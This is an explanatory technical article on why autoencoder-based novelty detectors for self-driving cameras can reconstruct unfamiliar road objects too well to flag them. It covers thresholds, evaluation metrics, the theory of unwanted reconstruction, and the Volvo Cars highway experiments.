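# Autoencoders that reconstruct unfamiliar road objects too well to flag them

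## How reconstruction error is meant to reveal an unfamiliar object

Reconstruction-based novelty detection is meant to warn a driving system when its camera picks up something absent from its training images. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that turns an image into a set of internal values and then builds a copy of the image from them. Engineers train the autoencoder on ordinary road scenes and expect it to copy other ordinary scenes well and unfamiliar content badly. The difference between the image and its copy, called the reconstruction error, serves as a novelty score, and a large error is supposed to mean that the image contains something unfamiliar.

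Driving systems need a warning about unfamiliar objects because the networks that interpret their camera images recognise only a fixed list of classes. These networks usually perform semantic segmentation, labelling every pixel with a class such as road, car or building. Most learn the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used collection of labelled street scenes, and when a cow or a piano is on the road, they must still give each of its pixels one of those 19 labels. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, note that these networks tend to be overconfident about objects of unknown kinds, so low confidence in the label is not a reliable way to detect them. An autoencoder provides a separate check that needs no labels and no examples of strange objects, which are rare and can be dangerous to film.

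### From camera frame to encoding and back

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which computes an encoding z = f(x) from the image x, and a decoder, which computes a copy x′ = g(z) from the encoding. The layer that holds the encoding is the bottleneck, and the space of all possible encodings is the latent space. Designers usually intend the bottleneck to be much smaller than the input, so that the network cannot pass every pixel through and has to rely on regularities its training images share, such as grey road at the bottom and sky at the top. These regularities should help little in reconstructing an image that lacks them.

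A convolutional autoencoder preserves spatial layout as it compresses and reconstructs an image. Its layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of where a local pattern, such as an edge, occurs. Pooling layers then shrink the maps. *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images* (Mosin, Staron and colleagues, 2022) describes a generic design of this type from work at Volvo Cars. A colour frame of 320 by 192 pixels goes through three rounds of filtering and pooling, each of which halves its width and height. This leaves a grid of 40 by 24 positions, on which the bottleneck layer computes 512 maps. Three rounds of filtering and enlarging then restore the grid to full size, and a last layer outputs the reconstructed image.

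The frame holds 320 × 192 × 3 = 184,320 values and the bottleneck holds 40 × 24 × 512 = 491,520, so the "compressed" version is more than twice as large as the original. Bottlenecks of this sort reduce only width and height. Mosin and colleagues also added skip connections, which carry encoder values around the bottleneck straight to the decoder. These made training easier, but they mean that the decoder no longer depends on the encoding alone.

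During training the network receives normal images and nothing else. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between input and copy, usually the mean squared error. For an image of width W and height H with C colour channels, this is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\left(x_{i,j,c}-x'_{i,j,c}\right)^2$$

With pixel values between 0 and 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1. Training needs no labels because the autoencoder learns to reproduce its input image. The engineers' choice of training images therefore determines which objects count as unfamiliar. If every training image shows an empty highway, even an ordinary car is unfamiliar.

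### From error to alarm

Turning the error into an alarm requires a threshold. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) explain how they set one for SelfOracle, a monitor they built for self-driving cars in a simulator. They run the trained autoencoder over normal driving frames and fit a gamma distribution (a skewed curve suited to quantities that are always positive) to the errors. Then they pick an acceptable rate of false alarms and set the threshold at the error that normal frames should exceed only that often. In their illustration, the fitted curve has shape 15 and rate 392, which gives a mean of about 0.038, and a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065. While the car drives, the monitor averages the errors of the last few frames, so that one odd frame does not set it off, and sounds the alarm when the average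 rises above the threshold. A human driver or a fallback routine then takes over.

Every step of this procedure uses normal frames, so it controls the rate of false alarms but doesn't determine how often the alarm will sound for something unfamiliar. It controls false alarms reasonably well. With a target of 5%, one version of SelfOracle raised false alarms in 4.2% of cases under normal conditions.

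Mosin and colleagues show how much the choice of threshold can matter. They tested one autoencoder on 100 simulated frames of empty highway and 31 with vehicles. A threshold of 0.0514 caught every frame with a vehicle but also flagged 61% of the empty ones. At 0.061, the autoencoder still caught 97% of the vehicle frames and flagged only 5% of the empty ones. Finding this better threshold requires the scores of the vehicle frames, but no such frames are available when setting up a monitor for unknown objects.

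The method assumes that an autoencoder copies unfamiliar content worse than familiar content. Training lowers the error on normal frames but does nothing to raise it on other frames, so a network that has become good at copying edges and textures in general may copy an unfamiliar truck along with the road. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, report that autoencoders tended to produce a lower-quality version of the input image regardless of its content. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, call the assumption "not generally reliable" and also describe the opposite failure, in which a network with too little capacity loses legitimate variation among normal inputs and so raises false alarms. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark framework for detecting unusual inputs in reinforcement learning,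 cautions against reading reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality.

Some invented numbers make the failure concrete. Suppose that the autoencoder copies the normal background with an error of 0.015, that the alarm threshold is 0.020, and that a truck of a kind absent from the training images fills 10% of the frame. The score of the frame is the average of the two errors, weighted by area:

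score = 0.9 × 0.015 + 0.1 × (error on the truck)

If the autoencoder reconstructs the truck badly, with an error of 0.10, the frame scores 0.0235 and triggers the alarm. If the error on the truck is only 0.012, the frame scores 0.0147 and there is no alarm. That score is lower than the 0.015 of the background alone, so the frame with the unknown truck looks more normal than the empty road. This is plausible, since the flat side of a truck may well be easier to reconstruct than the trees behind it. Even a much worse reconstruction can go unflagged, because the frame reaches the threshold only when the error on the truck reaches 0.065, more than four times the background error.

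Unwanted reconstruction is the accurate copying of something absent from the training data. A small object, such as a tyre covering 0.1% of the frame, can be missed for a different reason. The autoencoder copies it badly, but the error barely changes the average over the frame. A pixel-by-pixel map of the errors would reveal the tyre, but not an unfamiliar truck that the autoencoder copied well.

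### A changed setting or an unfamiliar object

Much of the encouraging evidence that autoencoders can detect anomalies comes from fog, rain and darkness, and it does not apply to trucks. Mosin and colleagues distinguish context anomalies, such as different weather or a city street in place of a highway, from semantic anomalies, such as an unknown object. A context anomaly usually changes a large part of the image, so the colours and textures of the whole frame can reveal it, whereas a semantic anomaly usually occupies a small part of an otherwise familiar picture.

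Other papers make the same division under different names. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) distinguishes domain-level cases (a new location, new weather, another time of day) from object-level cases, which it ranks as harder to detect. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) calls the two kinds covariate and semantic corner cases.

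This difference matters because an autoencoder with an averaged score could flag every foggy morning and still miss every truck. In the invented example, if fog raises the error from 0.015 to 0.022 across the whole frame, the score exceeds the threshold. If the autoencoder reconstructs the truck with the same error of 0.022 on a clear day, the frame scores 0.0157, far below the threshold, because only the truck's pixels have the higher error.

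Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle on night, rain, fog, snow and combinations of these, but not on unfamiliar objects. Mosin and colleagues found that earlier automotive work on autoencoders had not tested unfamiliar objects either, so they ran tests with vehicles on an otherwise empty highway.

### How researchers score a detector

At any threshold, a detector has a true positive rate, which is the share of anomalous cases it catches, and a false positive rate, which is the share of normal cases it wrongly flags. Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers prefer measures that cover many thresholds.

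AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. For example, if two truck frames score 0.0235 and 0.0147, and three empty-road frames score 0.014, 0.015 and 0.017, there are six pairs to compare. The first truck frame outscores all three empty frames and the second outscores one, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to score lower than normal frames, which would happen if the well-copied truck were typical.

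Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. To compute AP, we rank the cases from highest to lowest score and average the precision at each anomaly's rank. With two anomalies, at ranks one and four, the precision is 1/1 and then 2/4, so the AP is 0.75. Chan and colleagues use the precision-recall area as their main pixel measure because it emphasizes the rare class. For example, if there is one anomalous pixel and 100 of 1,000 normal pixels score higher than it, the AUROC is 0.90, but the AP is 1/101, about 0.01.

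FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies. If a detector must flag 60 of 200 normal frames to catch 19 of 20 anomalous ones, its FPR95 is 30%. A lower value is better. The measure suits safety applications, where missing an object is worse than raising a false alarm.

The SelfOracle results show that a monitor can have a fairly good AUROC and still miss most dangerous moments at its alarm threshold. Stocco and colleagues divided the driving into windows of about three seconds and tested whether the monitor flagged those that came shortly before a crash or a run off the road. For one of the driving networks, their variational autoencoder (whose encoding describes a probability distribution instead of a single set of values) had an AUROC of 0.902 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.354. At the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it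 caught 149 of 196 dangerous windows and raised 304 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms were false. The convolutional autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.821, but at its own 5% threshold it caught only 6 of the 196.

All of these measures can be calculated for whole frames or single pixels, but the two kinds of score are not comparable. Frame-level scores are for detecting whether anything in the picture is strange, while pixel-level scores are for locating it. Large objects dominate pixel-level scores because they contribute more pixels, so Chan and colleagues caution that these scores may neglect small anomalies.

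### The shared test images

Three collections of road images come up again and again in this field.

- Lost and Found, which Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) introduced in a paper of the same name, consists of 112 stereo video sequences with 2,104 annotated frames, and shows pallets, balls and other small obstacles on German streets and parking lots.
- Road Anomaly is a set of 60 web images that Lis and colleagues collected and annotated, with animals, rocks, lost tyres and construction equipment on or near the road. Chan and colleagues later revised and extended it to 100 images under the name RoadAnomaly21.
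- Fishyscapes is a benchmark from 2019 that, as Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, combines a relabelled subset of Lost and Found with Cityscapes scenes into which its makers pasted foreign objects.

Lost and Found labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both, so a detector trained on Cityscapes can score lower for treating a child as familiar. Fishyscapes leaves out the sequences that include them. The datasets differ even more in object size. According to Chan and colleagues, the average labelled obstacle in the Lost and Found test images covers 0.08% of the picture, against 4.12% for the average anomaly in RoadAnomaly21. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the worst possible reconstruction of an obstacle covering 0.08% of the picture would add less than 0.001 to the frame's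 mean squared error, so a detector has to score regions or pixels to work on Lost and Found.

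## Why an autoencoder can copy what it was never trained on

For the simplest autoencoders, we can work out exactly which inputs they reconstruct perfectly, and some of these lie arbitrarily far from the training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove this for linear networks, following a 1988 analysis by Bourlard and Kamp, and then look for the same behaviour in networks closer to those engineers use. Other researchers blame shared edges and textures, a learned copying operation, weak activations or gaps in the training data. The support for these explanations ranges from controlled experiments to a passing remark.

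### The zero-error proof

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses data by finding the few directions along which the data vary most and keeping only each point's position along them. This projects each point onto a flat surface, which is a line for one direction, a plane for two, and a higher-dimensional equivalent for more. The projection is PCA's copy of the point, so the reconstruction error depends only on how far the original point lies from the surface.

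Let V be the matrix whose d columns are the directions that PCA keeps, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and suppose that the data have a mean of zero. A data point x, written as a row of numbers, has the encoding xV and the copy xVVᵀ. Any point on the plane has the form a = cVᵀ, where the d numbers in c give the distance to travel in each direction. Its copy is

$$aVV^T = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a$$

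because VᵀV is the identity matrix, which leaves everything it multiplies unchanged. The copy equals the original and the error is exactly zero, whatever the size of c. To get far from the data, start at the projection of a training point on the outer edge of the data and move outward along the plane. The distance to every training point then grows without limit, while the error stays at zero.

A linear autoencoder has an encoding layer and a decoding layer, and no activation functions (which let a network represent curves). Training need not set its weights to V, but Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that at the optimum the encoder's weights are VC, where C is some invertible matrix. The decoder's weights are then C⁻¹Vᵀ, so C and C⁻¹ cancel and the network multiplies its input by VVᵀ, just as PCA does. Extra linear layers change nothing, because multiplying by several matrices in turn is the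 same as multiplying by their product. Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, only shift the plane so that it passes through the mean of the data.

Two dimensions are enough to see the consequence. Suppose that normal points lie between (0,0) and (2,2), close to the line through (1,1), and that the encoding holds one value. The trained autoencoder replaces both coordinates with their average:

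- The ordinary point (1, 1.2) becomes (1.1, 1.1). Both coordinates are off by 0.1, so the mean squared error is 0.01.
- The point (100, 100) becomes (100, 100), with an error of 0.
- The point (1, 3) becomes (2, 2), with an error of 1.

The detector catches (1, 3), which is off the line, but ranks (100, 100) as more normal than a training point slightly off the line. Whether it works depends on the direction in which the anomaly departs from the data, which nobody knows in advance.

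The proof applies only partly to photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference between two images can't exceed 1, so no image corresponds to a distant point like (100, 100). But a linear autoencoder still copies every image on its plane without error, whatever the image shows. If it copies two road scenes perfectly, it also copies a half-and-half blend of them perfectly, even though no working camera would record that blend.

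Bouman and Heskes credit an earlier paper, *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018), with the geometrical idea that anomalies can lie on the surface an autoencoder reproduces. That paper, which uses autonomous vehicles as its motivating example, also concluded that reconstruction error alone is not enough to measure novelty.

### Networks with ReLU and sigmoid units

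Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, and most use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Bouman and Heskes solve one ReLU case by hand. The data lie exactly on the diagonal, and the encoding has a single ReLU unit whose bias is large enough to keep it active for every training point. Over that range the network behaves like the linear autoencoder. Moving further out along the diagonal never switches the unit off, so the network also copies (100, 100) perfectly. Bouman and Heskes expect something similar in larger networks, because beyond the edge of the data there may be no more units to switch on or off, and the network's output then continues in a straight line.

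To check this, they trained small networks on artificial two-dimensional data: a single cluster, two clusters, and a noisy banana-shaped curve, with 100 points per cluster or curve. Most of the networks had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units. For the banana-shaped curve, they also tried a deeper network with layers of 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100 and 2 units. They mapped the reconstruction error over the area surrounding the data and counted any error below 0.1 as near-perfect copying.

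With ReLU units and a single cluster, the network copied points almost perfectly in a region well outside the data, with lower error there than in much of the area the data occupied. These regions were even larger for the banana-shaped data. With two clusters, the network also copied points in the empty space between them, perhaps because some units had hardly changed from their random starting values.

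Sigmoid units worked better. A sigmoid levels off for very large and very small inputs, so the network cannot continue in a straight line indefinitely. With a single cluster, the network stopped copying inputs well roughly where the data ended. With two clusters, the error in a band between them was still lower than for many normal points, though not all. Using sigmoids in every layer is not a practical fix, because deep networks built from them are hard to train. Image autoencoders typically use ReLU in most layers, with one sigmoid at the end to keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

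The evidence from these tests is six error maps, each from one trained network. It shows that nonlinear autoencoders can extrapolate and interpolate in this way, but not how often they do.

### A convolutional autoencoder on handwritten digits

For images, Bouman and Heskes used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Their autoencoder's encoder and decoder each had two convolutional layers, with ReLU units except for a sigmoid at the output. Fully connected linear layers led into and out of an encoding of only two values. Bouman and Heskes trained the autoencoder on a few of the ten digits at a time.

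Bouman and Heskes used an autoencoder with only two latent dimensions, so they could cover the latent space with a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, fed that image back into the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error. After training the autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they found a low-error region away from the training data. The image decoded from it shares strokes with the training digits but resembles none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the best-copied training image had an error of 8.47, about 600 times as high. (These errors may be summed over the whole image, since a mean over pixels between 0 and 1 could not reach 8.47.) After training on 0 and 1, they found a small low-error region where the two classes met. The image decoded from it was a mixture of a 0 and a 1, with an error of 0.022, against 1.61 for the best-copied training image.

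Another low-error region, at the edge of the 1s, produced a 1 with an unusual slant, which is a legitimate digit that a detector should not flag. An autoencoder has to generalise to some extent, or it would flag every new image, but its training does not teach it to distinguish a slanted 1 from a meaningless squiggle.

Whether the problem appeared depended on which digits served as normal data and on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. In some runs the low-error regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. For anyone building a monitor, this is worse than a consistent failure, because two networks with the same design and normal images may have different weaknesses, and testing on normal images alone will not reveal them. Bouman and Heskes advise searching a trained network for such regions before relying on it. A grid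 search is enough when the encoding has two values. For larger encodings, they suggest an optimisation method that adjusts a decoded image step by step to minimise its error.

The decoder generated all the anomalies in this experiment. This makes copying easier, because the decoder can already produce each image and the encoder only has to recover the right two values. Images of unfamiliar trucks come from a camera, and the experiment does not establish how often an autoencoder reconstructs real unfamiliar objects with low error. It does refute the argument that a small enough encoding makes it impossible to copy strange images perfectly.

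### Shared edges, strokes and textures

A more intuitive explanation is that unfamiliar objects consist of familiar parts. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* that an autoencoder will probably copy an anomaly well if the anomaly shares local patterns, such as edges, with the training images, or if the decoder is "too strong". They offer both ideas in a single sentence, to motivate a memory of stored normal patterns. Without a way to measure a decoder's strength, calling it "too strong" does little more than describe the failure again.

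The evidence for shared parts is much better. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained an autoencoder on all ten MNIST digits and tested it on digits with the top or bottom half blanked out. The AUROC was 0.523, barely better than chance. For images that joined the top of one digit to the bottom of another, it was 0.761. The autoencoder failed to reconstruct a picture of a shirt, and the AUROC for clothing images was close to 1, so it was not copying everything. Yoon and colleagues conclude that it learned to reconstruct the parts of an image separately, with no check on whether they belong together.

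They also trained ten autoencoders, each with one digit left out, and tested whether the missing digit scored as unfamiliar. The AUROC averaged 0.677 and was especially low for 1, 4, 7 and 9. A 4 laid over a 7 has roughly the shape of a 9, so the remaining digits already contain the missing digit's strokes. For the missing 1 the AUROC was 0.131, so the autoencoder usually copied 1s better than the digits it was trained on.

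Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, found where in the network the shared features lie. They used a hierarchical variational autoencoder, whose encodings run from fine detail at the bottom to general content at the top. After training on pictures of clothing, it reconstructed handwritten digits about as well as clothes. They then trained a second network on digits and compared the two networks' features on the same images. The features correlated strongly in the early layers, where both networks had learned much the same edge detectors, and less in the later layers.

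Havtorn and colleagues then replaced the fine-detail encodings computed from the image with values that the network predicted from the higher levels. The reconstructed digits now looked more like clothing, so the detail levels must have made the accurate copies possible. A novelty score based on how much this replacement lowers the model's estimate of an image's likelihood also worked better than the estimate itself. In separating digits from clothing, the ordinary likelihood estimate had an AUROC of 0.268 and the new score had 0.984. The second figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose the level at which to replace encodings by its results on the same digits. Both figures also concern likelihood, which includes more than reconstruction error.

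When they swapped the datasets, training the network on digits and treating clothes as the anomaly, the ordinary score worked. They argue that complex training images teach a network many low-level features, which also cover simpler images, while simple training images do not prepare it for complex ones. Yoon and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and tested it on uniform grey images. The AUROC was 0.006, meaning that a grey image almost always had a lower error than a photograph. The AUROC was 1 when the anomaly was random noise, which shares no regular features with photographs and is very hard to reproduce.

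### The identity shortcut

An autoencoder could also learn to pass its input straight through. You, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*, call this an identity shortcut, and show how easily it can arise in a single layer. Suppose that the layer computes

$$y = xw + b$$

and that training pushes y towards x. The simplest solution is to make w the identity matrix and b zero. The layer then reproduces normal inputs perfectly, and everything else too. A convolutional layer has the same option, since a filter with a 1 at its centre and 0 elsewhere simply copies the value beneath it. You and colleagues describe this as a "rough analysis", and it shows only that the shortcut is available to one layer, not that a deep network will take it.

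To test this, they trained three kinds of network on images of industrial products from 15 categories and measured detection every ten rounds of training. The networks reconstructed features that a pretrained network had extracted from the images, not the pixels. The error on normal samples kept falling, but detection performance, measured by AUROC, peaked and then dropped sharply. A rendering of the reconstructed features confirmed that the networks had reproduced the defects intact. Stopping at the peak would help, but finding it requires examples of anomalies, which are not available during training.

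The decline depended on how varied the training data was. When You and colleagues trained a separate network of the simplest kind for each product category, detection kept improving as reconstruction error fell. When they trained one such network on all 15 categories, reconstruction error was lower than with separate networks, but detection was much worse. *Dinomaly* (2024) describes the widely held view that this happens because the diversity of normal patterns drives the network to generalise to patterns absent from its training data. According to *ShortcutBreaker* (2025), earlier attempts to fix the problem by adding noise during training had limited effect on complex medical and industrial images.

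The shortcut cannot explain every case of unwanted reconstruction. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) argues that a small enough encoding makes the shortcut impossible, and Bouman and Heskes used an encoding of two values for this reason. Their autoencoder still copied images that resembled no digit. Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder was not an identity mapping either, since it could copy half a digit but not a shirt.

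### Smaller activations for unfamiliar inputs

In *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhou (2022) offers the size of the numbers the autoencoder has to reproduce as an explanation. An image of all zeros is the clearest example. If the network has no bias terms, every layer turns zeros into zeros, so the copy is perfect whatever the training data.

For inputs that are small but not zero, there is an upper limit on the error. Around any given input, a ReLU network acts as a linear function Γx + B, and so

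$$\lVert x - f(x)\rVert \le \lVert I-\Gamma\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert + \lVert B\rVert$$

where f(x) is the copy and ‖x‖, the norm, measures the overall size of the input. If B is small, a small input must have a small error. A large input need not have a large one, as the point (100, 100) demonstrates.

This matters when the autoencoder copies the internal features of a classifier, because classifiers tend to produce features with smaller norms for unfamiliar kinds of images. Zhou trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and an autoencoder on the classifier's features. When used to distinguish CIFAR-100 images from cropped images in another collection, TinyImageNet, the reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.367. Dividing the error by the norm of the original feature raised the AUROC to 0.986. Nothing else changed between the two tests, which is strong evidence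 that differences in feature size caused the poor first result. The experiment is not direct evidence about autoencoders that copy pixels.

### Gaps between clusters, and the normalised autoencoder

Training data often fall into separate groups, and an autoencoder may copy whatever lies between them. Yoon and colleagues show this with an autoencoder that encodes two-dimensional points as a single value, trained on two separate patches of points. As that value changes, the decoder's output moves smoothly along a curve. To reach both patches, the curve must cross the empty space between them, and the autoencoder copies points near this stretch better than some of its training points. The mixture of 0 and 1 that Bouman and Heskes found may be the same effect in images.

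Yoon and colleagues' remedy, the normalised autoencoder, makes good copying a limited resource. It treats the reconstruction error l(x) as the basis of a probability:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{\Omega}\exp\left(-\frac{l(x)}{T}\right)$$

Here T is a constant that sets how steeply probability falls as the error rises, and Ω is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible inputs add up to one. Because the total is fixed, a low error on blank grey images leaves less probability for the training images. Training the network to maximize the probability of the training images therefore lowers the error on them, as in an ordinary autoencoder, but also raises the error on other inputs that the network currently copies well.

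Those other inputs are hard to find. At each training step, a search starts from an image and changes it a little at a time to lower the reconstruction error, with random noise added so that it explores. Yoon and colleagues start this search from images that the decoder produces, after a preliminary search in the latent space for encodings that give low errors. Bouman and Heskes found their anomalies in much the same place. When the search started from training images, the average AUROC on the left-out digits was 0.679, about the same as the ordinary autoencoder's 0.677, but it was 0.955 when the search started from decoder outputs. For CIFAR-10 against plain grey images, the normalised autoencoder raised the AUROC from 0.006 to 0.963.

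The normalised autoencoder was also less sensitive to the size of its encoding. In a test with the digit 9 left out of training, the ordinary autoencoder's AUROC peaked at 0.825 with 8 encoding values and fell to 0.614 with 16. The normalised version scored above 0.825 at every size tested from 16 to 128, but did worse than the ordinary one at 8 or fewer.

Checking an image takes no longer than with an ordinary autoencoder, but training is slow because each search takes dozens of steps, and each step requires several passes back through the network. One round of training on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, took 500 seconds on a single data-centre graphics processor. The Volvo Cars frames have 60 times as many pixels. For those frames, the search would also have to find the low-error regions in a much larger space of possible images, and the results with the less suitable starting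 point suggest that the benefit disappears if the search misses those regions.

### Which causes could operate on road images

No proof covers a deep convolutional autoencoder trained on road scenes, and the experiments with digits, clothing, industrial products and thumbnail photographs do not settle why such a network can copy unfamiliar objects. The case for each cause depends on how well that cause fits the networks and images in question.

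The explanation that fits best is that unfamiliar objects share parts with familiar ones. In the Volvo Cars design, the bottleneck holds more values than the frame and has a position for every block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the network has ample room to describe each block separately. The decoder can then rebuild the corner of an unfamiliar truck without information about the rest of the truck, and that corner looks much like the corner of a building or a road sign. The result with plain grey images also suggests that the flat side of a truck is easy to copy.

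The same design could plausibly learn the identity shortcut, because it has an oversized encoding and skip connections. Feeding a trained network noise or scrambled images would help test whether it has. If these came out almost unchanged, the shortcut would be the likely cause.

The other explanations are harder to apply. Road images form groups, such as day and night or highway and city, but the gaps between these groups more obviously contain unusual scenes than unusual objects. Zhou's argument might extend to dark objects because their pixel values are small, but he measured classifier features. Extrapolation far beyond the data is the best proved of these mechanisms, but its scope is limited when every pixel must lie between 0 and 1.

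If the view that *Dinomaly* describes is right, the variety of the training images should also matter. A network trained on crowded city streets has to reproduce cars, people, trees and shopfronts, so it should be good at copying new objects too. A network trained only on empty highway should copy a car badly.

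## Vehicles on an empty highway: the Volvo Cars experiments

Mosin and colleagues tested almost exactly this prediction by training autoencoders on images of empty highway and checking whether images with a vehicle received higher anomaly scores. Some of their networks separated the two kinds of image almost perfectly, while others ranked nearly every vehicle image as more normal than an empty road.

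The task came from Volvo Cars, which was developing a function that would drive the car on approved highways while the driver looked elsewhere. The vehicles in these experiments stand in for unknown objects in general, since a monitor that sounded the alarm at every car would be useless on a real highway. The choice of object probably matters, although the team considered it irrelevant to assessing the method. A vehicle is often large and brightly coloured, and a tyre or a grey crate would be harder to find. An empty road is also about the least varied scenery for training a driving monitor, which should make the autoencoder less likely to reconstruct unfamiliar objects well.

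### Images, networks and scores

The experiments used one set of real images and two simulated sets, all of them small:

| Images | Training (empty road) | Test, empty road | Test, with vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (real) | 266 | 57 | 31 |
| Pro-SiVIC (simulated) | 256 | 100 | 31 |
| CARLA (simulated) | 389 | 48 | 50 |

KITTI is a widely used collection of recordings from a car driven on real roads. Pro-SiVIC is a commercial driving simulator with fairly plain scenery, and CARLA is an open-source one with more natural lighting, reflections and shadows. Both simulated sets show highways on a sunny day. The CARLA vehicles include motorcycles and bicycles with their riders. The team set aside another 130 CARLA images without vehicles to check the network's progress during training.

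The smaller of the two main networks is the three-stage convolutional design described earlier, with 3 million adjustable weights. The larger has 22 million, and its encoder follows VGG, a 16-layer image-recognition network. The team first used the small network for KITTI and Pro-SiVIC and the large one for CARLA. They then trained both networks, with and without skip connections, on both simulated sets for 50 and for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images).

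The team computed two novelty scores from each trained network. The first was the reconstruction error, summed over every pixel in the frame. The second used only the encoding. The team averaged each of the 512 maps in the bottleneck over the whole frame, which left 512 numbers per image. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples, then scored each image by where its 512 numbers lay relative to that boundary.

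### The pilot on real images

The team first selected 354 images from KITTI that resembled highway driving. After 1,000 epochs, the small network with skip connections had an AUROC of 0.613 for reconstruction error and 0.471 for the encoding score. With so few test images, the margin of error on 0.613 is about ±0.13 by a standard approximation, so even the higher score may have been no better than guessing.

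The example images suggest two reasons. The network reconstructed a silver car about as well as an empty road, and only a red car produced a clearly different error map. Tree outlines also caused errors, which raise a frame's score whether or not it contains a vehicle.

Mosin and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of training images may have hurt the result. KITTI contains few highway scenes without vehicles, and those are much alike, so the team moved to simulators, where they could make the images they needed. The pilot is therefore the paper's only test on real images. The authors also note that earlier studies consistently found that anomaly detection works worse on real images than on simulated ones, so the better figures from Pro-SiVIC and CARLA may not carry over to a real camera.

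### Yellow cars and grey cars

The same small network reached an AUROC of 0.976 on Pro-SiVIC. But most of the vehicles in these images were yellow, and a yellow patch on a grey road stands out by colour alone. To test how much the network depended on colour, the team repainted all the yellow vehicles grey in the test images and scored the edited images with the same network. Separately, they converted all the images to greyscale and trained a new network on them.

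| Pro-SiVIC test images | AUROC, reconstruction error | AUROC, encoding score |
|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 0.976 | 0.954 |
| Yellow vehicles repainted grey | 0.947 or 0.965 | 0.954 |
| Greyscale | 0.727 or 0.703 | 0.871 or 0.868 |

Where the table gives two values, the first comes from the paper's discussion of its curves and the second from its summary table. A second training run could explain the greyscale mismatch. It is less likely to explain the mismatch for the repainted vehicles, since both values should come from the network that scored 0.976 on the original images. The differences are too small to change the pattern.

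The clearest example of the effect of colour is a yellow car, whose image had the highest reconstruction error in the original test set, 0.2457. With the car repainted grey, the same image scored 0.1007, below the average for vehicle images. The team rescaled the scores, so these are not mean squared errors. The encoding score fell only slightly, from 0.1713 to 0.1662.

A car's colour can greatly affect its pixel error, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the network has not learned to reconstruct cars and fills the car's place with road grey, with red, green and blue values of 0.5 each. If the real car is yellow, with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the mean squared error on it is 0.137. If the car is a slightly lighter grey than the road, with values of 0.6 each, the error is only 0.01. The network has failed equally badly on both cars, but the yellow one's error is almost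 14 times as high. A grey car can therefore have a low error even if the network has not reconstructed it, because the car resembles the road.

Most of the vehicles were yellow, but repainting them lowered the AUROC only slightly, so the network must have had cues other than colour. The AUROC dropped much more for greyscale images, but that drop is harder to interpret. Removing all colour changes the background as well as the vehicles, and the greyscale figures come from a separately trained network, which could have been worse for unrelated reasons.

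### The cost of catching the last vehicle

Mosin and colleagues want a safety monitor's threshold to catch every vehicle image, and they compare the scores by how many empty roads it flags. For reconstruction error on the original Pro-SiVIC images, catching the last of the 31 vehicle images raised the share of flagged empty roads from 5% to 61%.

That last image, the hardest to detect, also accounts for most of the gap between the AUROC and a perfect score. Pairing each of the 31 vehicle images with each of the 100 empty roads gives 3,100 pairs. An AUROC of 0.976 means that the vehicle image had the lower score in about 74 of them. The hardest image scored below roughly 61 of the empty roads, so it accounts for about four-fifths of the wrongly ranked pairs.

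The encoding score caught all 31 vehicle images while flagging only 13% of the empty roads, so the authors judge it more suitable for a safety monitor, even though its AUROC was lower. The comparison is fragile because it depends entirely on the one vehicle image that is hardest for each method to detect. When the team repainted the yellow vehicles grey, reconstruction error's false positive rate at full detection improved from 61% to 52%, although its AUROC fell. On greyscale images, catching every vehicle meant flagging 82% of the empty roads with reconstruction error and 65% with the encoding score.

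The paper also wrongly describes the 61% as the share of alarms that are false, when it is the share of empty roads flagged. At this threshold there are 61 false alarms and 31 correct ones, so 66% of the alarms are false. By the paper's interpretation, 13% of the encoding score's alarms would be false, but there are 13 false alarms and 31 correct ones, so the share is 30%.

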